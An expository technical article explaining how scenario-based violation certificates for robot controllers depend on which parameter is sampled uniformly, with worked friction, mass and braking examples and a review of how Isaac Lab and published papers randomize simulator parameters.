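# Why a uniform distribution over simulator parameters is not a neutral choice

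## What a violation bound over simulator parameters says

A scenario certificate is a statistical guarantee about a controller, the program that turns a machine's sensor readings into commands for its motors. To obtain one, an engineer runs the controller many times under random conditions and checks each run against a requirement. If the results are good enough, the engineer can state, for example, that "with confidence 99.9%, the probability of failure is at most 5%". The method suits controllers that can't be analysed by hand, especially neural networks. Engineers often do the runs in a simulator, where a crash does no damage.

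A simulator needs numbers that nobody knows exactly, such as the friction between a robot's foot and the floor or the mass of the load in its gripper. Such a number is a parameter if it stays fixed during a test run, and noise if it varies within the run, as the force of a gust of wind does. Often the engineer knows little more about a parameter than its range. For example, a robot arm might have to carry a load of between 1 and 10 kilograms without dropping it. With a given controller, the arm drops the load at some masses, and these masses form the failure set.

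Simulator parameters are drawn at random at two stages. During training, many developers use domain randomization, in which they repeatedly redraw the parameters so that the controller learns to cope with the whole range. Certification then uses fresh draws and a controller that no longer changes. Both stages need a sampling distribution, and a common choice is the uniform one, which gives intervals of equal length equal probability. This choice is not neutral, though it looks it, because it depends on how the engineer describes the load. The engineer could equally well use the load's mass, the logarithm of its mass, or one over its mass (which fixes how strongly a given force accelerates it), and a draw that is uniform in one of these quantities is not uniform in the others. The choice of quantity is called the parametrization, and the certificate depends on it.

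### From clean tests to a bound

The violation probability V = P(F) is the probability that a fresh draw from the sampling distribution P lands in the failure set F. The definition goes back to work on finding a controller, which is a harder problem than testing one. Calafiore and Campi (2005) treated that problem in *Uncertain convex programs*.

A design is a vector γ of d decision variables. It satisfies the requirement at parameter value δ if f(γ, δ) ≤ 0. The analyst wants the design that minimizes the objective while meeting this constraint at every δ, but there are infinitely many values of δ. The analyst therefore draws N values independently from P and solves the problem with only those N constraints. The solution γ* satisfies the requirement at all N drawn values, but we don't yet know how much of the remaining parameter space it fails on.

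The scenario theorem settles this under two conditions. The constraints must be convex in γ (roughly, a blend of two acceptable designs is again acceptable), and the sampled problem must always have exactly one solution. Then

Prob{ V(γ*) > ε } ≤ Σ C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N, and the probability on the left runs over the N draws. If N is large enough to bring the right-hand side down to β, the violation bound ε holds with confidence 1 − β. The right-hand side is a binomial tail: the chance of fewer than d hits in N tries when each try hits with probability ε. Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved the result, and nobody can improve it across the board, because for one class of problems (they call it fully supported) the inequality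 is an equality.

*The scenario approach for systems and control design* (Campi, Garatti and Prandini, 2009) uses a simpler sufficient condition, N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d), in a tutorial example. With three decision variables, ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰, it gives N = 5,206. Solving the binomial condition directly for the same values gives about 2,900. Calafiore and Campi's 2005 rule, N ≥ d/(εβ) − 1, would have required an N of three trillion. Nearly all of the reduction comes from β, which now enters only through its logarithm.

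Testing a finished controller is the easiest case, and the bound for it takes three lines to derive. Suppose that the violation probability exceeds ε. Then each draw misses the failure set with probability below 1 − ε, and N independent draws all miss it with probability below (1 − ε)ᴺ. To hold the chance of such a lucky run to β or less, choose N so that (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β, which means

N ≥ ln(1/β) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

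This is the theorem with d = 1, where the sum has a single term. For ε = 5% and β = 0.001, the numerator is 6.908 and the denominator is 0.0513. The quotient is 134.7, so N = 135. After 135 clean tests, the engineer may state with 99.9% confidence that the violation probability is at most 5%. Reducing β to 10⁻⁶ only doubles N to 270, but reducing ε to 1% at the original confidence raises N to 688. An engineer with a fixed number of tests can instead solve for the violation bound, ε = 1 − β^(1/N).

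The 99.9% confidence is a property of the testing procedure. If a thousand laboratories each tested a controller whose violation probability was just above 5%, about one of them would see 135 clean runs and issue a false certificate. The confidence is not the probability that a particular controller is good, which would also depend on how many bad controllers get tested.

The derivation also assumes that the controller does not depend on the draws. The formula therefore doesn't apply if an engineer trains a network on 135 parameter values, or repairs it after a failure and reruns the same 135. The engineer needs to draw a new sample after the last change. The version with d decision variables allows the same sample to be used for both the design and the guarantee, but only for convex problems, and training a neural network is not one.

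Akella, Ahmadi and Ames (2022), in *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification*, extended the zero-failure test from pass and fail to a robustness score, which is zero or more if the run was satisfactory. The single decision variable is a floor under these scores, set at the lowest one observed. They tried the method on three simulated robots from the Robotarium, a multi-robot testbed. The robots had to reach their goals within 30 seconds and stay at least 15 centimetres apart. For ε = 2.75% and β = 10⁻⁶ the formula gives N = 496, and they ran 500. The lowest score was 0.0103, which is above zero, so the runs supported a safety claim. In 20,000 further runs, only 0.13% scored below the floor.

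They then repeated the procedure 50 times. The fraction of runs below the floor never exceeded 1.14%, compared with the permitted 2.75%. In at least one repetition, however, the floor was −2.26. The bound on the scores was still correct, but a floor below zero does not certify safety. With six robots instead of three, 500 runs were again enough, because the formula does not depend on the problem's dimension.

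### What "distribution-free" covers

The calculation of N = 135 used no fact about P. The same number applies to a uniform distribution, a bell curve or any other distribution, provided that the draws are independent and all come from the same distribution. Statisticians call such results distribution-free. Calafiore and Campi noted that their own rule holds "irrespective of the underlying probability P", and that an analyst can therefore apply it without knowing P.

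The guarantee depends on the distribution P even though the number of tests does not, because the quantity that the tests bound is V = P(F). Calafiore and Campi pointed out in the same passage that the analyst uses P both to sample the uncertain parameter and to measure the quality of the result.

Suppose that the controller for the arm with the load of 1 to 10 kilograms fails, unknown to everyone, for every load lighter than 1.4 kilograms. If an analyst draws the mass uniformly, the failure set takes up 0.4 of the 9 kilograms, so the violation probability is 4.4%. If another analyst draws it log-uniformly, so that equal ratios of masses get equal probability, the change-of-variables formula gives 14.6%. A violation bound of 5% therefore holds under the uniform draw, but the violation probability under the log-uniform draw is almost three times that bound, even though the controller and its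 fault are the same. Both analysts are correct, because they use "violation probability" to mean different quantities.

### Samples from nature and samples from a program

Whether anyone has to choose a parametrization depends on where the samples come from.

Sometimes the parameter samples come from the real world. In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) consider a drone that has to reach a target zone past obstacles, in wind whose strength and direction vary from day to day. The weather follows an unknown distribution, and each new day of flying is one draw from it. Their method uses some of the sampled environments to learn a policy (the controller) and the rest only for verification. The conditions on each day are known only through a limited number of flights, so they use those flights to compute a lower bound on the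 policy's performance in each verification environment. The guarantee bounds the violation risk, which is the probability that performance on a further day falls below a stated level.

In this procedure, a day counts as one day however wind is described, so a violation bound of 5% refers to 5% of days. The analyst does not have to choose between wind speed, its logarithm and the pressure the wind exerts, or measure the wind at all. Calafiore and Campi had the same situation in mind when they wrote of samples that reach the analyst directly as observations. Ten consecutive days in June are still not independent draws from the year's weather, and next year's distribution may differ from this year's, but these are questions of fact that more data can answer.

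Schnitzer and colleagues add in a parenthesis that the new day may also be a simulated one. A simulated day has no weather until someone writes code to draw it, and that code must specify a quantity, a range and a distribution. If it draws a wind speed uniformly between 0 and 15 metres per second, the violation probability refers only to that distribution. The theorem still applies with the same N, but the 5% no longer refers to a fact about the world. The analyst may not even have chosen the distribution knowingly, since it may be one of the simulator's default settings.

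The tutorial by Campi and colleagues contains a good example, although they use it for another purpose. They design a compensator, a device that cancels noise, for a system with four uncertain coefficients. One of these, a, is the share of the output that carries over from one time step to the next. The four coefficients are functions of two numbers, θ₁ and θ₂, which they draw uniformly from the square where each ranges from −1/3 to 1/3. With confidence 1 − 10⁻¹⁰, the resulting compensator keeps the output variance at or below 1.16 for all but at most 1% of the systems in the set.

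The 1% is a fraction of the θ-square, and the values of a are distributed very unevenly over that square. By their formula, a equals 0.45 at the centre, which is the nominal system, and rises so steeply around it that a is practically 0.95 almost everywhere else. A uniform draw of θ₁ and θ₂ gives an a below 0.945 only 0.4% of the time, whereas a uniform draw of a itself between 0.45 and 0.95 would do so 99% of the time. Since 0.4% is less than the permitted 1%, the theorem alone would allow a compensator that misses its target on every system with a below 0.945, including the nominal one. The actual compensator doesn't do this (the variance on the nominal system is about 0.12), but we know that from examining the compensator rather than from the certificate.

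### What authors take the probability to mean

If P does not come from nature, "probability" in the certificate needs an interpretation. Researchers have proposed several, and these interpretations justify different uses of the same number.

Campi and colleagues give P two possible meanings. It can be the likelihood with which situations occur, or it can describe only "the relative importance we attribute to different uncertainty instances". Calafiore and Campi drew the same distinction in 2005. If P is a likelihood, ε is a prediction that can be tested in the field. For example, if ε is 0.05, at most about fifty of a thousand machines should meet a parameter value at which the controller fails. If P is a set of importance weights, ε is only an upper limit on the total weight the analyst has given to the parameter values at which the controller fails. It doesn't predict how often failures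 will occur, and a customer who would weight the cases differently has no reason to accept it. Both meanings are legitimate, but the certificate looks the same under both, and neither paper requires the analyst to state which one applies.

A third reading treats ε as a volume rather than a likelihood or a measure of importance. Calafiore and Dabbene (2005), in *Average and Worst-Case Techniques in Convex Optimization with Stochastic Uncertainty*, remark that under a uniform distribution the violation probability measures the volume of "bad" parameters, the ones at which the solution violates its constraint. Their example is a fitting problem with three uncertain numbers, uniform on a cube with sides from −1 to 1. They asked for ε = 10% with β = 0.001, which took 386 draws by the formula they used, and a much larger sample afterwards put the actual violation probability near 0.5%. So the solution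 fails in about one two-hundredth of the cube. It is doubtful that this reading escapes the problem of parametrization, even if it seems to assume nothing, because a cube in these three numbers is not a cube in their exponentials or reciprocals.

Akella and colleagues also describe the bound in terms of volume. If the simulator contains noise, the controller may fail on some runs and succeed on others at the same parameter value, so there is no sharp failure set. In that case ε bounds a weighted volume, in which each starting state and parameter value counts in proportion to its probability of failure. Without noise, every weight is 0 or 1, and the weighted volume is the ordinary volume of the failure set. In their Robotarium example, the uniform draws covered robots' starting positions and goals on a flat surface, where ordinary position coordinates are the obvious choice. Friction, mass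 and stiffness have no such obvious coordinate, so choosing a uniform distribution over them is harder.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2025) are more open than earlier work about where P comes from. Their paper, *Convex Computations for Controlled Safety Invariant Sets of Black-box Discrete-time Dynamical Systems*, describes a search for regions of a system's state space in which a suitable control input can keep the system for at least one more step. They sample states uniformly and call the uniform distribution a user-specified reference measure, adding that it is "not the true state distribution". Their guarantee therefore concerns a fraction of the region's volume. Yet they also write that a system starting in the region stays there at the next step "with high likelihood". That follows only if the starting state is uniformly distributed over the region, and a running system may instead spend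 most of its time in the small fraction that the guarantee leaves out. A customer who sees only "99%" on a data sheet, without the paper's careful definitions, will also mistake the volume fraction for a likelihood.

Chi, Turrini and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs*, come closest to declaring plainly that their parameter distribution is an assumption. They study models of network protocols and distributed algorithms that have to satisfy up to five requirements at once, and whose transition probabilities depend on unknown parameters such as the rate of packet loss. They distinguish two kinds of chance that a single "probability of failure" tends to blur. The sampling distribution describes how configurations differ, while the model's transition probabilities describe random behaviour within one configuration.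 They write that the sampling distribution may come from operational data or be "specified as a testing assumption". Theirs is uniform over a box, with most of the parameters between 0.33 and 0.66, and they state explicitly that it is not a measured deployment distribution.

They also apply the zero-failure formula to many claims at once. For each requirement, they first compute a region of parameter values that should contain its violations, then check with 256 fresh draws whether any violation lies outside it. For all 84 bounds to hold together with 97.5% confidence, they divide the permitted error of 0.025 by 84, which gives β ≈ 0.0003 for each. If none of the 256 draws is a violation outside the region, ε = 1 − β^(1/256) is 3.1%, the figure they report for 27 of their 28 requirements. The statistics are sound despite the small sample, but the 3.1% bounds a share of the parameter box.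 Converting it to a share of real networks would require measuring how packet loss varies among them.

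## Converting a uniform draw from one parameter to another

The robot arm's violation probability was 4.4% when the analyst drew the mass uniformly and 14.6% when the analyst drew it log-uniformly. Anyone who knows the failure set can calculate such probabilities by hand. In practice, analysts seldom know it and can only bound how much the probability might change with the choice of distribution, but the conversion is easiest to learn on known sets.

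### The change-of-variables formula

Let θ be the parameter, with a range from a to b, and let g be a smooth function that only rises or only falls over that range, such as the logarithm. To draw uniformly in g, the analyst picks a number evenly between g(a) and g(b) and then finds the θ that belongs to it. The chance that θ lies between a and some value t is therefore the share of the g-scale between g(a) and g(t):

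P(θ ≤ t) = |g(t) − g(a)| / |g(b) − g(a)|.

The density of θ is the rate at which this probability grows as t moves up the range. Differentiating gives the change-of-variables formula for a uniform draw,

p(θ) = |g′(θ)| / |g(b) − g(a)|,

where g′ is the slope of g. Where g is steep, a short stretch of θ covers a long stretch of the g-scale and so collects many draws. The logarithm has slope 1/θ and the reciprocal has slope −1/θ², so both are steepest at the low end of the range.

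| Uniform in | Density at θ | Probability of a value below t |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 1/(b − a) | (t − a)/(b − a) |
| log θ | 1/(θ · ln(b/a)) | ln(t/a)/ln(b/a) |
| 1/θ | ab/((b − a) · θ²) | (1/a − 1/t)/(1/a − 1/b) |

The right-hand column is usually enough. For the arm, which drops loads lighter than 1.4 kilograms, a = 1, b = 10 and t = 1.4. The middle row gives 0.336/2.303, which is the 14.6%, while drawing 1/mass uniformly would give 0.286/0.9, or 31.7%. If a failure set consists of several separate intervals, the analyst adds up their probabilities.

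### New units and new draws

Taking the logarithm of masses that have already been drawn is easy to confuse with drawing new masses uniformly in the logarithm. Suppose an analyst draws 135 masses uniformly between 1 and 10 kilograms, then replaces each recorded mass with its logarithm. The histogram changes shape, with only 24% of the values in the lower half of the logarithmic scale. But each entry still represents the same load, so the arm drops the same loads as before. The violation probability is still 4.4%, and the certificate is unaffected.

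Now suppose the analyst instead draws the log-mass uniformly from its range (0 to 2.303). This gives more light loads, and the violation probability is 14.6%. The analyst has applied the same rule, "take it uniform", to a different quantity and got a different distribution of loads.

Re-expressing a distribution in terms of another parameter does not change any probabilities. The choice of parameter can still affect a certificate, because drawing uniformly over a different parameter generally gives a different distribution.

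Linear changes are the exception, because they keep a uniform draw uniform. If g(θ) = cθ + k, the slope is c everywhere, c cancels, and the density is 1/(b − a) again. So it doesn't matter whether the analyst draws a mass in kilograms or grams, a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, or a logarithm to base e or base 10. For the same reason, two quantities that sound different can lead to the same draw. A tyre with friction coefficient μ can slow a car on a flat road by at most μ times the acceleration due to gravity, so a draw that is uniform in friction is also uniform in the greatest possible deceleration. Braking distance from a given speed is proportional to 1/μ, so a draw that is uniform in braking distance is uniform in 1/μ.

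When the distribution comes from measurement, the rule "take it uniform" is not used and only the first operation applies. In *Road Grip Uncertainty Estimation Through Surface State Segmentation*, Maanpää, Pesonen and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to predict the grip of the road ahead from camera images, using data from 1,538 kilometres of driving in Finland with an optical sensor that recorded grip. The networks also predict the fifth percentile of the grip, the value that the true grip should exceed 95% of the time. A braking system can put that percentile straight into the formula for braking distance to get the 95th percentile of the distance. Converting the whole distribution to distances first would give the same answer.

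### The friction example

Suppose an emergency braking controller fails whenever the friction coefficient μ, which ranges from 0.1 to 1.0, is below 0.2. The coefficient is the largest horizontal force the tyre can exert on the road, divided by the load on the tyre.

- Uniform in μ: the failure set covers 0.1 of a range of 0.9, so the failure probability is 11%.
- Uniform in log μ: it covers ln 2 of a range of ln 10, or 0.693/2.303, which is 30%.
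- Uniform in 1/μ: the range runs from 1 to 10 and the controller fails between 5 and 10, so the probability is 5/9, or 56%.

All three lines use the same car, controller and range. An engineer could also draw uniformly from the highest speed at which a car can stop within a fixed distance. That speed is proportional to the square root of μ, and the draw would put 19% of the probability on the failure set. A uniform draw of braking distance also depends on the slope of the road. Trafitec's *Braking distance, friction and behaviour* (2024) gives the formula from the Danish road standards, in which the distance is proportional to 1/(μ + s), where s is the grade of the road. On a 5% downhill stretch, s is −0.05, and a uniform draw of the distance puts 70% of the probability on the failure set.

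The friction coefficients reported in three sources for dry, moist, wet and snowy roads are all above 0.2. Müller and Müller's *Comparison of standardised roughness measurement methods and friction potential tests* reports 2,080 full-braking measurements along a route in and around Berlin. The maximum friction coefficient on dry, moist and wet roads ranged from 0.5 to 1.05, so ordinary roads without snow or ice are in the upper part of the coefficient's range. Snowy roads have lower coefficients. Maanpää and colleagues give a general range of 0.3 to 0.4, and *Experimental Study on Road Friction Variation and Stopping Distance Uncertainty* (Karyotakis, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports averages of 0.33 to 0.44 on packed snow, depending on the tyres, the speed and the patch of track.

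Kurczyński and Zuska (2022), in *Analysis of the Impact of Invisible Road Icing on Selected Parameters*, braked a minibus on summer tyres from about 50 km/h, ten times on each surface. It slowed at an average of 8.21 m/s² on dry asphalt and 2.27 m/s² on black ice, which correspond to friction coefficients of about 0.84 and 0.23. Their ice was thin, and the tyres damaged it as the runs went on. They cite decelerations of 1.18 to 2.55 m/s² for a thick, undamaged layer, or coefficients of roughly 0.12 to 0.26, and coefficients of 0.06 to 0.17 for mixed ice and snow. So the failure set in the example consists mostly of icy roads, although thin black ice like theirs would fall just outside it.

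In a run of 135 tests, a uniform draw of μ puts about 75 on roads with μ above 0.5 and about 15 on roads with μ below 0.2. A uniform draw of 1/μ reverses those numbers, and a log-uniform draw puts about 41 in each group. The median μ is 0.55 under the uniform draw of μ, 0.32 under the log-uniform draw and 0.18 under the uniform draw of 1/μ. In the same measurements, these values correspond to wet, snowy and icy roads respectively.

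The lowest cited value, 0.06, is below the range in the example. Extending the range down to it raises the failure probability from 11% to 15% under the uniform draw of μ, from 30% to 43% under the log-uniform draw, and from 56% to 74% under the uniform draw of 1/μ. The last two draws can't extend to zero, because neither log μ nor 1/μ has a finite value there. Anyone who samples in these quantities therefore has to justify the lower limit with particular care.

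Some simulators compute friction from the weather instead of drawing it. *muSync-GS* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that produces driving videos in which rain and snow change both the look of the road and the grip of the tyres. In its model, friction falls linearly as snow covers the road, then stays at the value for snow once the cover is complete. Suppose a tester holds the snowfall rate constant and draws the duration uniformly from zero to twice the time that full cover takes. Half of the draws then have the same, lowest friction. A controller that fails only on a fully covered road would fail in 50% of these draws, but a uniform draw of friction between the same two limits would have zero probability of producing that value. The density formula doesn't apply because many durations lead to one friction value, so g has no inverse. The tester has to work out which durations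 lead to failure and measure their share of the range.

### A failure at the other end

In the friction example, drawing μ uniformly gives the lowest failure probability and drawing 1/μ uniformly gives the highest. However, drawing the reciprocal uniformly is not always the cautious choice.

Suppose a robot has to carry loads of between 0.1 and 10 kilograms and drops everything heavier than 5. If the analyst draws the mass uniformly, the robot fails over 5 of the 9.9 kilograms in the range, so the failure probability is 50.5%. If the analyst draws the logarithm of the mass uniformly, the probability is ln 2/ln 100, or 15.1%. If the analyst draws one over the mass uniformly, the range is again 0.1 to 10, but the robot fails only between 0.1 and 0.2, so the probability is 0.1/9.9, or 1.0%.

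The order has reversed because this robot fails at large values, and the log-uniform draw and the uniform draw of the reciprocal both put more probability on small values than the uniform draw of the parameter does. On any positive range, the uniform draw of the parameter gives the lowest of the three failure probabilities if a robot fails at every value below some threshold, and the highest if it fails at every value above it.

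If one over the mass were drawn uniformly, this robot would pass all 135 tests needed for a 5% violation bound about one time in four. The resulting certificate would be true, since the 1.0% violation probability is below 5%, even though the robot drops half of the loads in its range when the range is measured in kilograms.

When failures occur in the middle of a range, their probabilities under the three draws follow neither order. For example, a braking controller might handle dry roads and ice well but fail on snow, where μ is between 0.3 and 0.4. The log-uniform draw gives the most cautious estimate of its failure probability, 12.5%, compared with 11.1% under the uniform draw of μ and 9.3% under the uniform draw of 1/μ.

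Each added parameter multiplies the number of possible uniform distributions. Suppose a delivery robot fails only when the floor's friction coefficient μ is below 0.2 and the load weighs more than 5 kilograms, with the same ranges as before and independent draws. Drawing μ and the mass uniformly gives a failure probability of 11.1% of 50.5%, or 5.6%. Drawing 1/μ and the mass uniformly raises it to 28%, while drawing μ and 1/mass uniformly lowers it to 0.11%. The highest figure is 250 times the lowest, yet an analyst could describe any of the three methods as "uniform sampling over the stated ranges".

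### The design moves as well

So far the controller has been fixed and only the probability has changed. If an engineer also uses the sampling distribution to choose a design, the resulting machine changes too.

Suppose that a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) on a flat road must be able to stop before a stationary obstacle. Ignoring reaction time, its braking distance is v²/(2gμ), or 20.4/μ metres, where g is now the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The engineer wants the shortest gap that suffices in 95% of draws. Braking distance grows as friction falls, so the engineer puts the fifth percentile of μ into the formula.

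Under the uniform draw of μ, the fifth percentile of μ is 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.145, which gives a gap of 141 metres. Under the log-uniform draw, the fifth percentile is 0.1 × 10^0.05 = 0.112, which gives a gap of 182 metres. Under the uniform draw of 1/μ, the 95th percentile of 1/μ is 1 + 0.95 × 9 = 9.55, which gives a gap of 195 metres. The table shows how often each gap would be too short if μ followed one of the other draws.

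| Gap | Too short, uniform in μ | Too short, uniform in log μ | Too short, uniform in 1/μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 141 m | 5% | 16% | 34% |
| 182 m | 1.4% | 5% | 12% |
| 195 m | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |

The car would need 204 metres to be safe over the whole range. It would stop in 25 metres on dry asphalt, with the coefficient of 0.82 that Maanpää and colleagues give as typical. So the iciest roads in the range determine all three gaps, and the gaps differ because those roads have a different weight in each draw.

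Small differences in friction matter so much when friction is low because stopping distance depends on the reciprocal of the friction coefficient. Karyotakis and colleagues braked the same car repeatedly on the same surface to see how much the results varied when everything else was kept as constant as possible. On wet asphalt at 60 km/h, their estimates of the coefficient spanned 0.07, which they convert to about one metre of stopping distance. On a slippery basalt surface, the estimates spanned only 0.02, around an average of 0.19. If that range is centred on the average, the same formula gives a difference of nearly eight metres.

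A fresh sample won't reveal the problem if it comes from the same distribution the engineer used for the design. Each gap is too short in 5% of new draws from its own distribution, which is uniform in μ for the 141-metre gap and uniform in 1/μ for the 195-metre gap. The discrepancy appears only when someone tests the 141-metre gap on draws that are uniform in 1/μ, where it is too short about a third of the time.

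The choice of parameter can also change the controller that domain randomization produces. If the developer draws μ uniformly, about 11% of training runs take place on roads with a friction coefficient below 0.2. If the developer draws 1/μ uniformly, the share is 56%, so braking well on ice has a much larger effect on the average performance that the controller is trained to improve.

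## Finding out what the simulator actually sampled

To convert a uniform distribution over one parameter into a distribution over another, the analyst has to know which quantity the simulator sampled. Papers and test reports often give only a phrase such as "mass and friction randomized uniformly". The number in the configuration file may be uniform while the mass or friction used in the physics calculation follows a different distribution. To determine which quantity was sampled uniformly, the analyst needs the code and the values it produced.

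### What the randomization functions do

Isaac Lab, an open-source framework for training robots in simulation, has a function that randomizes the masses of a robot's parts or of other objects. The user supplies two numbers and a distribution, which can be uniform (the default), log-uniform or Gaussian. The two numbers are the ends of the range for a uniform or log-uniform distribution, but the mean and standard deviation for a Gaussian. A user who switches to a Gaussian and leaves the numbers at 1 and 10 will therefore get a negative mass in 46% of draws.

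The user also chooses what the function does with the number it draws:

- Replace: the number becomes the mass, which then follows the chosen distribution.
- Scale: the function multiplies the default mass by the number. A uniform draw stays uniform and a log-uniform draw stays log-uniform, because multiplying a mass only shifts its logarithm.
- Add: the function adds the number to the default mass. A uniform draw stays uniform, but a log-uniform one does not stay log-uniform. Suppose the default is 5 kilograms and the function adds a log-uniform amount between 0.1 and 5. Half of the resulting masses are below 5.7 kilograms, whereas a log-uniform draw of the mass itself over the same range, 5.1 to 10, would put half of them below 7.1.

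The function makes a separate draw for every body the user selects. Suppose a robot has twelve links of equal mass, and each link's mass is scaled by its own factor, drawn uniformly between 0.8 and 1.2. Each link's mass is then uniformly distributed, but the total mass is not, because heavy links tend to offset light ones. If the controller fails whenever the whole robot is more than 10% too heavy, it fails with probability 0.1%. If a single factor scaled all twelve links together, that probability would be 25%. Both set-ups fit the description "link masses randomized uniformly by ±20%".

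Friction has its own function, which always draws the coefficients uniformly. It draws them once, when the simulation starts, to create a fixed number of materials. It then assigns these materials at random to the robot's collision shapes (the simplified solids that the simulator uses to detect contact). The default number of materials is one, so a user who overlooks this setting tests the same friction in every run.

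Even a larger number of materials can undermine the certificate, which assumes independent draws. Suppose the friction of one shape decides whether a run fails, and the violation probability is 5%. With a fresh draw for each test, the chance that all 135 tests pass is 0.1%. If the tests share 64 materials, that chance rises to 5.6%. Further tests can't bring it below 3.8%, the chance that none of the 64 materials lies in the failure set. The remedy is to create far more materials than there are tests (PhysX allows 64,000) or to restart the simulation with a new random seed for each test.

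Because every shape gets its own material, a four-legged robot usually has different friction under each foot. If each coefficient is drawn uniformly between 0.1 and 1.0, the chance that all four feet are below 0.2 is about 0.015%, although on an icy floor all four would be slippery at once. The gravity function has the opposite problem. It draws one value and applies it to every copy of the robot running in parallel, so a thousand parallel runs all have the same gravity.

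These functions change between versions. In August 2025 the developers of Isaac Lab turned the randomization functions into classes and added checks on the ranges used for scaling. The mass function described here has the older form. Isaac Lab's *Extensions Changelog* lists version 6.6.1 of the core package in June 2026 and no changes to mass or friction randomization from mid-May onwards. An analyst should still read the file from the version used to run the tests. Other toolkits offer different options. For example, the mass function in DexForce's source code for EmbodiChain accepts a range and a switch for relative changes, but has no setting for the distribution.

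### What published tables list

Many papers on domain randomization include a table of ranges. *SimVLA* (Baik and Lee, 2026) used Isaac Lab to train a controller for kitchen tasks, such as putting a mug in a sink, without any real-world data. Its table lists about forty randomized quantities. Most of the physical ones are uniform, some are Gaussian, and lighting brightness is log-uniform. To set the brightness, Baik and Lee multiply a base intensity of 3,000 by 2 to a power drawn uniformly between −1.5 and 1.5. The next table shows how much the choice of distribution matters for three of these quantities. The furniture gain sets how strongly a simulated door or drawer holds its position.

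| Quantity and range | Draw they used | Event | Chance if uniform | Chance if log-uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object mass, 0.1 to 0.5 kg | Uniform | Below 0.2 kg | 25% | 43% |
| Furniture gain, 1 to 25 | Uniform | Below 5 | 17% | 50% |
| Light intensity, 1,061 to 8,485 | Log-uniform | Below 3,000 | 26% | 50% |

Baik and Lee give only the usual reason for randomizing, robustness to differences between the simulator and reality. They don't explain why they sample brightness log-uniformly but gain uniformly, even though gain has the larger ratio of maximum to minimum. The reason may be convention, since photographers count light in factors of two.

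Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, trained a two-wheeled robot that then rode a kilometre-long mountain-bike trail. Their table gives ranges of 0.5 to 1.2 for static and dynamic friction, 0.9 to 1.1 for the mass factor, and 0 to 0.03 for joint friction. They randomized fewer parameters than an earlier project with the same robot, but over wider ranges, because this made tuning easier. Easier tuning is a sensible reason to choose a training range, but it is unrelated to how often a real trail has a friction coefficient of 0.5.

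The same table describes training, not the simulated tests. For their evaluations in simulation, Jenelten and colleagues switched off all randomization and set friction to the midpoint of its range, 0.85, so their simulated failure rates refer to a single friction coefficient. A developer who needs a certificate could easily make the opposite mistake and reuse the training configuration for testing. The violation probability would then depend on a distribution that someone chose to make learning easier.

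*Learning What Matters* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to giving a reason for choosing one quantity over another. It studies how a robot should move to learn about unknown parameters such as friction, and scores each movement by how much it reveals about them. The score depends on units, because expressing a mass in grams instead of kilograms divides the information about it by a million. The paper therefore uses only physically meaningful parameters, which avoids "the degeneracy caused by arbitrary unit scalings". This is a reason to prefer friction to, say, the weights of a neural network, but it doesn't help us choose between mass, log-mass and one over mass, which all have a physical meaning.

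### Friction at a contact

Friction acts between two surfaces, but a friction coefficient in a configuration file usually describes only one, so the simulator has to combine two coefficients into one. It may take their average, minimum, product or maximum. Suppose the emergency braking controller from the previous section, which fails when μ is below 0.2, runs in a simulator that gives the tyre and the road a coefficient each. If both are independent and uniform between 0.1 and 1.0, the pair is a uniformly random point in a square of area 0.81, and the failure probability is the fraction of that area where the combined value is below 0.2.

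The average is below 0.2 when the two coefficients add up to less than 0.4. This happens in a corner triangle with an area of 0.02, or 2.5% of the square. The minimum is below 0.2 unless both coefficients are above 0.2, which gives a probability of 1 − (8/9)², or 21%. The maximum is below 0.2 only if both coefficients are below 0.2, which gives (1/9)², or 1.2%. The product is below 0.2 in the part of the square under the curve y = 0.2/x. That part has an area of 0.2 × ln 5 + 0.01, or 41% of the square's area of 0.81.

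Analysts often randomize the coefficient of only one surface. The last column of the table shows what happens if the road's coefficient stays at 1.0.

| Combination rule | Failure probability, both surfaces drawn | Failure probability, road fixed at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.5% | 0% |
| Minimum | 21% | 11% |
| Product | 41% | 11% |
| Maximum | 1.2% | 0% |

The zeros are the most dangerous entries. When the simulator averages the two friction coefficients and the road's is 1.0, the combined coefficient runs from 0.55 to 1.0, even though the range in the configuration file starts at 0.1. The tests therefore never include a slippery road, and the controller would pass all of them.

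The rule also affects how to read Baik and Lee's table. They draw the static friction of objects between 0.2 and 0.6 and that of the robot between 0.7 and 1.0. When the gripper holds a mug, the lowest possible coefficient is 0.45 under averaging, 0.2 under the minimum, 0.14 under the product and 0.7 under the maximum. A gripper that drops mugs when the coefficient is below 0.4 would pass every test under averaging or the maximum.

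To find the rule, the analyst first has to identify the physics engine, the part of the simulator that calculates motion and contact. NVIDIA's *Newton Physics Backend* describes two for Isaac Sim, which Isaac Lab runs on: PhysX, the default, and Newton, which is newer and open-source. A team that trains with one and certifies with the other should check whether both combine friction the same way. If they don't, the distribution of contact friction can change while the randomization settings stay the same.

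### Static and dynamic friction

Most simulators distinguish static friction, which resists the start of sliding, from dynamic friction, which acts during sliding. The static coefficient should be at least as large as the dynamic one. If a program draws the two independently from the same range, half of the pairs break this rule. The two ranges in Baik and Lee's table overlap only partly, but independent draws would still give 28% of objects a dynamic coefficient above the static one.

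If the dynamic coefficient is larger than the static one, Isaac Lab can clip it to the static value. When the two ranges are the same, clipping makes the coefficients equal in half of all draws. Jenelten and colleagues noticed the many equal pairs in a plot of 1,000 pairs and changed the procedure. They draw the dynamic coefficient uniformly from 0.5 to 1.2, then the static one uniformly between that value and 1.2. They describe clipping as the default, but in the Isaac Lab code discussed above it is off unless the user turns it on, which is another reason to read the code of the installed version.

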